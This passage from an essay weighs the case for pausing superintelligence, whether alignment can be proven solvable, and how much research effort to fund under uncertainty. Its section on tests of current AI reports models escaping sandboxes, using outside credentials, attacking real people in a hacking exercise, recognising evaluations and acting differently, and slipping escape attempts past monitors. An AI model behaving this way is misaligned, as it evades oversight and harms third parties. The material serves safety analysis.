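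Bostrom's model can favour much longer waits if the aim is changed to humanity's survival. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance (*s*) of wiping humanity out each year, and a successful superintelligence would end those dangers. The best time to launch is then when the risk of a launch has fallen to *s*/(*s* + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which that risk falls each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait is 38 years instead of 9, and the remaining risk is under 1%. If it falls by 1% a year, the wait is about 170 years, whereas Bostrom's original model favours launching at once. With the new aim, an immediate launch is best only if the risk falls by less than about 0.1% a year. These figures ignore the benefits people miss while they wait, and they depend on a guess about *s*.

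Even so, counting future people does not require waiting for perfect safety. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same kinds of risk for humanity as a whole and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always make humanity safer, presumably because a partial fix can persuade such people to launch when they would otherwise wait.

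The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's conclusion more strongly. In *Full speed ahead* (Haggstrom), he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Older people generally have more to gain from an early launch in Bostrom's models, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI could kill him before he is 65.

### Limits tied to safeguards

Some AI companies now propose to hold back conditionally. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people and require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing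 each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

The proposal would measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that predicting the next word is as hard for the model as picking among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the proposal leaves out where that limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

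Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, the company has held back at least once without an agreement. But a limit does not yet oblige anyone to stop if no one has defined where it lies and no one is checking compliance.

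Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published his company's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but explained why this one would make a poor limit. Developers take the score after a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The score therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could game it easily, and that a limit based on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning. A company could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

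Even with a better measure of capability, companies would still lack an agreed test for whether their safeguards are sufficient. If they can't show that their safeguards are sufficient, they should stop under their own rule, which turns a limit on pace into a halt. If they accept weaker evidence so that they can continue, the rule achieves much less.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Governments would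 need figures like these to enforce either a speed limit or an off switch, because enforcement depends on knowing what work the labs are doing.

### Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes a more detailed proposal, "Plan A", in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of 80,000 Hours. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research. AI development would continue more slowly, pause in the mid-2030s once systems outperform top human experts, and reach superintelligence in 2040. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause could continue indefinitely.

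Kokotajlo doesn't think a pause of a few months would be enough. An AI with bad aims might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the worst failures and fix them. They may also have to stop and start again several times as methods for building AI change. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade, but he thinks it plausible that a huge number of aligned AIs, as capable as human researchers and much faster, could do it in a few years.

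Plan A differs from MIRI's proposal on who would do the safety research. Without a pause, the time available for AI-assisted safety research shrinks as AI speeds up the research that makes AI dangerous. Under Plan A, that time lasts as long as the agreement does, so making researchers ten times as productive produces ten times as much safety work. The drawback is that AI would already be close to the dangerous level, and people would have to trust it with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid that by enhancing people instead, but they would have to maintain a halt for much longer.

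The agreement would depend on inspection because neither country trusts the other. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and monitor. The initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and the team expects a secret project on smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones. Companies would publish their research methods, which would help safety researchers and make unsafe practices easier to spot.

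Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, and Plan A deals with some of them better than others. One danger is that chips keep accumulating during the pause, so AI advances more suddenly when it ends. Kokotajlo proposes that the two countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it collapses, but a government that expected a race would have strong reason to refuse. Bostrom also fears that a strict worldwide ban could become permanent, or that the body enforcing it could become tyrannical. Plan A has no single world regulator, and it lets people enjoy many of AI's benefits during the pause, which should make the pause easier to sustain. But it sets no final date, so people who value superintelligence more than those benefits would still have to wait.

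A pause by the leading company alone avoids most of these dangers, because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But it would probably be too short to solve alignment. Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months, and Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year.

Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. He favours it because he thinks every alternative is worse. The plan depends on inspection devices that companies and governments have not yet installed, so he wants people who understand hardware to start building and testing them now.

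## Whether the problem can be solved: impossibility arguments and failed attempts

How long a halt would have to last depends on whether alignment can be solved. A halt gives researchers time if the problem is merely hard, but if no solution exists, the halt would have to be permanent and the research would be futile. People who think the problem is hopeless either argue that a solution cannot exist or point to the failed attempts to find one.

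### The missing proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, observes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that safety researchers assume people can control highly capable machines. He knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that this is possible in principle. He adds that computer scientists ordinarily check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before trying to solve it.

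Yampolskiy is right that this is an assumption. But engineers seldom have proof in advance that a machine is possible, and they usually prove it by building one. An inventor in 1890 who wanted proof that aeroplanes could fly before working on them would have waited until 1903. It is more reasonable to demand proof from a company that wants to build a superintelligence, because the company is relying on a solution to exist, whereas a researcher looking for one only needs it to be possible. Yampolskiy's observation is therefore a better argument for holding back from building a superintelligence than for ending safety research.

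*The Control Problem*, an online post that takes up his point, gives historical examples on both sides. Flying machines and moon rockets once seemed impossible but turned out to be only very hard. Inventors tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, which could never have worked. The mathematician David Hilbert spent some thirty years on a programme to secure the foundations of mathematics. When he declared "We must know. We will know!", Kurt Gödel had already found his first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent set of rules for proving things about whole numbers can prove every truth about them. The post concludes that safe AGI could be either kind of problem. It suggests that Open Philanthropy, which had bet tens of millions of dollars on research that assumes a solution exists, should spend a few million finding out whether one does. That seems worthwhile,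 since a sound answer either way would redirect far more money than it cost.

The Fifteen puzzle shows what such an answer requires. The mathematics site Cut the Knot lists it among problems that really are impossible, some of which people attempted for thousands of years. Numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame with one gap, and half of the starting positions have no solution. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, each move swaps the gap with a neighbouring tile and so puts the gap on the other colour. Returning the gap to its starting square therefore takes an even number of swaps. But if the puzzle is complete except that tiles 14 and 15 have changed places, solving it would take an odd number of swaps and leave the gap where it started, which is impossible.

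Someone who slides tiles for a week learns only that they haven't found a solution, while the colouring argument covers every possible sequence of moves. The argument also depends on the rules, because anyone can swap the two tiles by lifting them out. An impossibility proof about AI would likewise have to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of, and it would apply only to designs that fit its assumptions.

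### Rice's theorem

Such proofs often start from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof fits in a paragraph. Suppose a company sells a checker that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. You want to know whether some unrelated program *P* ever finishes when it runs on an input *x*. You write a new program *Q* that runs *P* on *x*, throws away the result and then does something unsafe. If *P* never finishes, *Q* never gets to the unsafe part. So *Q* is unsafe exactly when *P* finishes, and the checker's verdict on *Q* answers your question about *P*. But Alan Turing proved in 1936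 that no program can answer that question for every *P* and *x*, so the checker cannot exist. (This counts a program that runs forever and does nothing as safe. If you count it as unsafe, end *Q* with something safe and the argument still works.)

People cite this theorem because an AI system is a program and safety seems to be a property of what the program does. It follows that nobody will ever build a universal safety test for AI.

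That is a real limit, but the theorem leaves open whether somebody can prove a particular program safe, especially one designed for the purpose. Suppose a program chooses its reply from a list of a hundred approved sentences. However complicated the method of choosing, a short proof shows that it will never print anything else. *Open Conjectures and What These Limits Mean* presents Rice's theorem as a trade-off between soundness and completeness. A sound program checker never approves an unsafe program, a complete one never rejects a safe program, and no checker can be both. Engineers who care about safety can give up completeness by refusing to run any program that arrives without a proof they can check, even though this means rejecting many safe ones. Software engineers already work this way on some critical programs.

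The reply doesn't show that today's AI systems can be proven safe, though. Their developers trained them instead of designing them for proof, and a sound checker would probably reject nearly all of them. A proof would also need a precise definition of "unsafe", which is hard to write when the harm depends on how people and institutions react to what the system does. The open question is whether anyone can build a powerful AI in a form that people can check, and Rice's theorem doesn't answer it.

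Sawsan Haider combines the halting problem, Gödel's theorem and several other limits to argue that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. She defines complete control as fully predictable actions and total adherence to safety requirements. I expect most people to grant the conclusion once they see the definition, but safety may not require predictability. A chess programmer can make sure that a strong program plays only legal moves without being able to predict which ones it will play.

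### Machines that rebuild themselves

*The Control Problem* relies mainly on a different argument, from Forrest Landry, the mentor of the post's author. It concerns AI that can run, repair and replace its own parts without people. To stay safe, such an AI would have to keep sensing its surroundings, predicting the effects of its actions, comparing those effects with its values and correcting its mistakes. Each step misses something, and small effects that are missed can grow into large ones.

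Meanwhile the parts wear out, and the machinery makes new ones that vary slightly in hardware and code. Variants whose side effects help keep them running and get them copied will become more common, whatever anyone intended, much as in natural selection. But hardware and people mostly need different conditions. Human bodies need to stay near room temperature, while machines tolerate a far wider range, and making their parts can require extreme heat and pressure. Conditions on the planet would gradually shift to suit the machines, and people would die out. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. If the argument is right, good initial aims would not help, because selection would eventually override them.

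The post leaves out the formal reasoning. Remmelt Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* outlines three steps it would have to complete. The first is to find a theoretical limit on controlling any AGI by any method, the second is to show that AGI drifts towards lethal conditions in a way that lies beyond that limit, and the third is to derive a contradiction with long-term safety. This is a research programme, and the second step looks hardest because imperfect control can still be enough. A human body contains trillions of cells, and selection favours any that multiply without restraint, yet most bodies keep cancer in check for decades.

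Machines can also copy information far more accurately than cells can. If a system keeps three copies of each piece of data and uses the majority version, and each copy has an independent one in a million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion. The post's answer is that correcting errors at one level does little about errors at a higher one. That is true, since a system can copy a bad decision perfectly, but it shows only that the higher levels need their own safeguards, not that such safeguards couldn't work.

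Readers of the post raised similar doubts. One argued that an aligned superintelligence would foresee the drift and prevent it. The author replied that this assumes the control in dispute. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *The Control Problem*, valued the evolutionary perspective but could not find the claimed logical necessity, partly because machines have the rest of the solar system to work with. This reader thought that claiming to have shown unsolvability detracted from a useful idea.

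*Designing for perpetual control*, a later version of the argument, opens with Yampolskiy's 2024 remark that physics rules out perpetual motion, yet people in AI promise a "perpetual safety device" that keeps every new version as safe as the last. A reader pointed out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic would apply to us. It does apply, and nobody can guarantee that humanity will never destroy itself.

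The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds, because a perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics, and nobody has found a corresponding law that rules out lasting safety. Lasting safety also doesn't require every generation of AI to be free of risk. If each new generation has a 1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, humanity has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred generations. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total risk stays below 2%, however many generations follow. Long-term safety therefore depends heavily on whether each generation makes the next one safer, which people can study.

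### What a proof would change

If someone proved that part of the problem is unsolvable, researchers should stop looking for whatever the proof rules out, but the hazard would remain. The table lists some possible results and the protection that each would still allow. Only the result in the top row is an established theorem.

| What the proof shows | What people could still do |
|---|---|
| No test can judge every program | Build systems designed for checking |
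| No AI that keeps learning can come with a guarantee | Use AI that stops learning before release, or limit what it can affect |
| AI that maintains itself eventually makes the Earth unliveable | Keep AI dependent on people for power and parts |
| People cannot control any superintelligence | Stop at weaker AI |

Each result further down the table is a reason to restrict more of the activity. *The Control Problem* likewise argues that if AGI could not be contained, that would be sufficient reason never to come near building it. If so, a halt would be permanent, and effort would have to go into enforcing it and into living well without the technology.

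A proof might show that disaster is certain, or only that safety cannot be guaranteed. In the second case, the risk could be 1% or 90%, and people would still have to weigh it against the benefits, as in Bostrom's models. Even certain disaster might not persuade everyone to hold back. If extinction came 400 years after the launch, as Landry's estimate allows, people alive today could live much longer first, so the case for holding back would depend largely on concern for later generations.

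### Two decades of trying

*The Control Problem* also argues against alignment on the grounds that the field's founders tried to solve it for two decades without success. But the history in MIRI's 2024 strategy shows that the institute spent much less than two decades working directly on the problem. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up AI, and it turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, it concentrated on building communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well.

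In 2013 MIRI turned to theoretical research called "agent foundations", roughly the mathematics of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions, including decisions about itself. From 2017 to 2020 it mainly pursued new research directions that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They spent the next two years looking for better plans, continued both kinds of research on a smaller scale, and wrote up their views.

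The 2020 verdict therefore covers about four years of work by one small institute. Two people lost hope in a set of methods, which is useful evidence about those methods but much weaker evidence about all the others. Yudkowsky did not conclude that the problem was unsolvable. *The Control Problem* quotes his 2022 list of ways AI could kill everyone, in which he says he means only that people are not on course to solve these problems in practice, in time and on the first critical try.

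MIRI also thought that most other alignment researchers were working on topics unrelated to the central difficulties, or were assuming those difficulties away. If so, their lack of success is little evidence that those difficulties are insoluble, because they had hardly tried to solve them.

The reader who guessed that only 10 to 20 people, many with the same assumptions, had developed original approaches also argued that their attempts would all fail together if those assumptions were wrong. Fifteen failures might then give little more reason for pessimism than one. (A failure also gives less reason for pessimism if the attempt was unlikely to succeed.) This reader thought researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and wanted more people to develop their own approaches.

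Another commenter had argued with MIRI since 2011, when they thought it was overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly. They now suspected it was overconfident in the other direction. They put the chance of doom from an alignment failure at about 50%, and thought that more than enough to justify a pause. People can therefore support holding back without believing that the problem is hopeless.

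### When the thing sought does not exist

The reader meant the comparison with the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, as encouragement. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but never gave up the older picture of space and time. Once Einstein gave it up, a field that had seemed stuck moved quickly.

But nobody ever found the ether, because it didn't exist, and Einstein succeeded by doing without it. Long failure can be a sign that what people are looking for doesn't exist, and mathematics has an even clearer example.

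The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn and stretch all the arrows in a space in a consistent way. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator sends some smaller part of the space, such as a line through the origin, into itself. The problem is whether this is also true in a separable Hilbert space, the standard kind of infinite-dimensional space. Mathematicians proved it for many special types of operator, but for decades nobody could prove it for all of them. In the 1970s Per Enflo found a counterexample in a Banach space, a more general kind of space, but that left the question about Hilbert spaces open.

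*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports a counterexample in a separable Hilbert space. Anthropic posted it on 2 December 2026 in a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Everyone who had tried to prove the general statement had been looking for a proof that does not exist. They could not have learned this from their failures alone, because they might also have failed to prove a true statement if its proof was very difficult.

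The earlier theorems about special types of operator still hold despite the new counterexample. Alignment could turn out similarly. There may be no single formula for human values and no training method that keeps every possible system honest, but some systems may still be safe for reasons people can understand. Researchers who have long failed to find a general solution should spend some of their effort trying to show that none exists, and some on narrower cases.

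### What tests of current AI show

Researchers can now also look for evidence in real systems. One kind of test uses a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic weakened a sandbox and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

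*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs a test of this kind, in which the model gets a routine task and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made reaching outside much rarer.

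The behaviour matters outside the laboratory too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

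A fall from 39% to 3.1% therefore looks like progress on a real fault, and it counts against the idea that nothing works. But the newer model often suspects that it is being tested, which makes the fall harder to interpret. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The same figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

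Suppose Mythos 5.2 had the same tendencies as Mythos 5 whenever it took a situation to be real, but always behaved well when it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in 92% of the sandbox scenarios, it would misbehave in 39% of the other 8%, or 3.1% of all the scenarios. A model that had actually improved could get the same score.

Some evidence counts against so bleak a reading, because a model can notice a test without acting on it. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript. Awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. If such awareness had prevented misbehaviour in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and nothing else had changed, the rate would have fallen only from 39% to about 22%. The comparison is rough because the audits and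 the sandbox test used different situations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, though such an estimate would settle the matter.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institutions closest to the evidence, Anthropic and AISI, also disagree. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the replayed hacking exercise, but they differ over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test. Earlier in the year, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but those models could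 tell tests from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless until its developers deploy it, and wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings.

Anthropic does not treat its results as proof of safety. After the incidents in cybersecurity tests, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low, but says such judgements ultimately come down to "vibes".

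A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy had worried that there might soon be apparent progress on alignment and that most people would be unable to tell whether it was real. The 2026 tests show that developers can make some bad behaviour much rarer in models that people can still supervise. They are little help in judging whether the same methods would work on a system that surpasses its supervisors, so optimists and pessimists about that question can both accept every figure above.

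### Alignment as upkeep

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that it is probably a mistake to ask whether anyone can "solve" alignment. It compares alignment to raising children, staying married, keeping peace between countries and running an economy. People have to keep managing these tasks for as long as they last, because everyone involved keeps changing. The essay also doubts that there is a fixed target to align AI with, since users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things. It still favors developing the best alignment techniques possible, to support a process of correction that never ends.

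This helpfully corrects the idea that a single paper could solve the problem permanently. But it differs less from solving the problem than it seems to, because a well-maintained arrangement can itself be a solution. A bridge needs inspection and repair for as long as people use it, and engineers can still say they know how to build a safe one.

Upkeep also works only while people can notice mistakes, survive them and correct them. The essay's author admits to struggling to keep two ten-year-olds in line, despite being much smarter and more powerful than they are. A superintelligence would have that advantage over people. If it resisted correction, its first serious mistake could end the process, so before turning it on, its developers would at least have to ensure that it would let people correct it.

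Mistakes are also getting harder to notice. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that overseeing AI agents in use matters more because alignment is not solved. But they find that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

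## How much effort is worth spending when the difficulty is unknown

Nobody has shown whether alignment is solvable. Research funders and people choosing a career still have to decide how much effort to put into it. Some simple models can help them work out what their uncertainty implies. The inputs are guesses, so the answers are rough, but the models show which guesses affect the answers most.

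### An even spread over orders of magnitude

Anyone who has proofread a few pages can estimate how long the whole book will take, but nobody can make such an estimate for building an economical fusion reactor or precisely describing human values. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt assumed that each such problem has a difficulty *D*, meaning that *D* units of effort solve it completely and anything less achieves nothing.

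Cotton-Barratt was considering people so unsure of the difficulty *D* that they would give at most about a 30% chance that it lies between any given amount and ten times that amount. Such people have little reason to think a difficulty of 100 to 1,000 researcher-years is more likely than one of 1,000 to 10,000. He therefore suggested spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible difficulty *x* to the highest, *y*, which makes a flat box on a graph. Real beliefs would look more like a smooth hump, but in his example the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

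The chance of success follows directly. On the logarithmic scale the whole range has length ln(*y*/*x*), and *z* units of effort cover ln(*z*/*x*) of it. The chance that *z* units are enough is the fraction covered:

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Within the range from *x* to *y*, each doubling of effort adds ln 2 / ln(*y*/*x*) to the chance of success, so going from 10 units to 20 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. When total effort is *z*, one extra unit adds about 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*x*)), which halves each time total effort doubles.

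This assumes that a solution exists. One reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he expected to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that if a problem may be impossible, one should multiply the result by *p*, the probability that it can be solved.

Suppose a safety problem would take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years if it is solvable, and the odds that it is solvable are even. The range covers four factors of ten, so each has a 25% chance of containing the difficulty of a solvable problem. Now suppose researchers put in 1,000 years without success. They have covered half the range, so a solvable problem had a 50% chance of lasting this long, while an unsolvable one was certain to. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is solvable is now

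(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

If the problem is solvable, its difficulty lies between 1,000 and 100,000 researcher-years. Doubling the effort to 2,000 researcher-years covers ln 2 / ln 100, or 15%, of that remaining range on a log scale. The chance that the doubling solves the problem is therefore a third of 15%, or about 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of failed effort.

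| Researcher-years so far | Chance it is solvable | Chance that doubling the effort solves it | Chance that one more researcher-year solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3.8% | 1 in 180 |
| 100 | 43% | 4.3% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 5.0% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 6.0% | 1 in 115,000 |

The next doubling looks better and better even as the problem looks less and less solvable. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) explain the same effect in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a letter that is 80% likely to be somewhere in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk, but also leaves fewer drawers where it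 could be.

When a problem's difficulty is unknown, work on it can be divided into stages, each of which doubles the total effort so far. After 10,000 researcher-years, the next doubling has a slightly better chance of solving the problem than the doubling after 1,000, but it takes ten times as much work. The last column of the table is therefore the one to use when deciding whether to fund more work.

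Someone has to guess the box's upper edge. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) avoids this by using a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The paper applies it to the time until AI researchers would know how much further they had to go before building AGI. With this distribution, the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is α/*z*, where α is a constant that sets how fast the tail thins out. As in the box, this chance is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent. But a Pareto distribution assumes eventual success, and the problem may be unsolvable. It also puts a lot of its probability early. MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced the work, quotes its conclusion that people should emphasise short-term strategies much more than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median.

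### When to stop

The usual economic model of a project that may be impossible is simpler still. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, use it to study prizes for inventions. If the invention is feasible, steady work succeeds at a constant rate *r*, and otherwise it never succeeds. The work costs *c* a year, and a solution is worth *V*. If the chance of feasibility was *p*₀ at the start, then after *t* years of failure it is

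*p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*) / (*p*₀e^(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*₀).

Another short stretch of work brings an expected benefit of *prV* a year and costs *c* a year. The belief *p* only falls, so once the work stops being worthwhile it stays that way. The best time to stop is when

*p* = *c*/(*rV*).

To find out how long that takes, it is easier to work with odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). They start at *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) and shrink by a factor of e^(−*rt*). Setting them equal to the odds at the stopping point gives

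*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) × (*rV*/*c* − 1)].

Suppose a problem has even odds of being solvable and *r* = 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years for a solution if it is solvable. If a solution is worth 100 times the yearly cost, work should stop when the probability that the problem is solvable falls to 1/(0.05 × 100), or 20%. Without a success, the odds take ln 4/0.05, or about 28 years, to fall from 1 to 1/4. If a solution is worth 1,000 times the yearly cost, the threshold is 2%, which takes ln 49/0.05, or about 78 years, to reach. The first 28 years have a 37.5% chance of success, and the next 50 add only about 11 percentage points.

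If the chance of solvability is 10% instead of 50%, the smaller prize does not justify starting at all, and the larger one justifies about 34 years of work. A higher success rate can lengthen or shorten the project. With even odds of solvability and *V* = 100*c*, a rate of 0.02 is only just too low to make starting worthwhile, 0.05 justifies 28 years, and 0.2 justifies 15. When a solvable problem would probably be solved quickly, a few years of failure are strong evidence that it isn't solvable.

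A constant *r* assumes that people know roughly how long a solvable problem should take. In the box they don't, and a bigger prize then justifies much more extra work. Another researcher-year is worth adding as long as the prize, valued in researcher-years, is larger than the second number in the last column of the table. A prize of 10,000 therefore justifies about 700 researcher-years, and a prize of 100,000 justifies about 8,600. Making the prize ten times as large justifies about twelve times the effort, compared with less than three times in the constant-rate example.

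Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, find that it can be right never to stop searching. In their example, after Alphonse Laveran found the malaria parasite in 1880, researchers could investigate whether it spread through soil, water or living animals, and some of these experiments were much cheaper than others. A failure in soil might mean that their methods could not detect the parasite anywhere, but if the methods did work, it made water and animals more likely. (Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes spread it.) In the model, at most one of a continuous range of projects can succeed, and their costs rise without limit. A searcher who starts with the cheapest should continue, at an ever slower pace, until one succeeds, which may never happen.

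The two models disagree because they treat failure differently. In the constant-rate model, another year of failure makes researchers more pessimistic about whether the problem is solvable, but a solvable problem stays exactly as hard as before. In Benkert and Letina's model, each failure rules out a place where the solution might have been. Researchers who can list distinct possibilities and rule them out should therefore be slower to quit than researchers who keep repeating one kind of attempt. Benkert and Letina warn outsiders against telling such a project to stop too soon, since what looks like stubbornness may be a sensible response to past failures. Their result depends on being able to shrink the effort indefinitely, but a real team needs at least one person. Below that level, "search ever more slowly" amounts to Hamming's habit of keeping a problem in mind.

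These rules are about research only, and the hazard remains when the research stops. Holding back from the dangerous activity changes what *V* means. With the activity under way, *V* is mostly the harm averted. If people have stopped it, *V* is the value of being able to resume it safely. (Bostrom's launch-timing model is about when to resume.)

### Preparing first or starting at once

We can compare building capacity with direct work if there is a deadline. Suppose the harm arrives after *T* years. A team can start on the problem now, with a success rate of 0.05 a year if the problem is solvable, or it can first spend five years on training and instruments that triple the rate to 0.15.

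If *p* is the chance that the problem is solvable, the team's chance of success is

*p*(1 − e^(−0.05*T*)) if it starts now, and

*p*(1 − e^(−0.15(*T* − 5))) if it prepares first.

Preparing is better when the second exponent is larger in size:

0.15(*T* − 5) > 0.05*T*, so 0.10*T* > 0.75, and *T* > 7.5.

So the preparation pays off only if the deadline is more than seven and a half years away. In general, *s* years of preparation that multiply the rate by *m* pay off if *T*, the number of years until the deadline, is greater than *sm*/(*m* − 1). If five years of preparation double the rate, the deadline must be more than 10 years away, and if they raise it by only a fifth, more than 30.

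A team that prepares does three times as much work per year in the years left after preparing, so preparing is the better choice when it leads to more total work by the deadline. This comparison doesn't depend on how likely the problem is to be solvable or on how its possible difficulty is distributed, so people who disagree about whether it can be solved can still agree about whether to prepare.

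The gain from preparing depends on the deadline. If the problem is solvable and the harm is 20 years away, preparing raises the chance of success from 63% to 89%. With six years left, it cuts the chance from 26% to 14%, and with three years left, it cuts the chance to zero.

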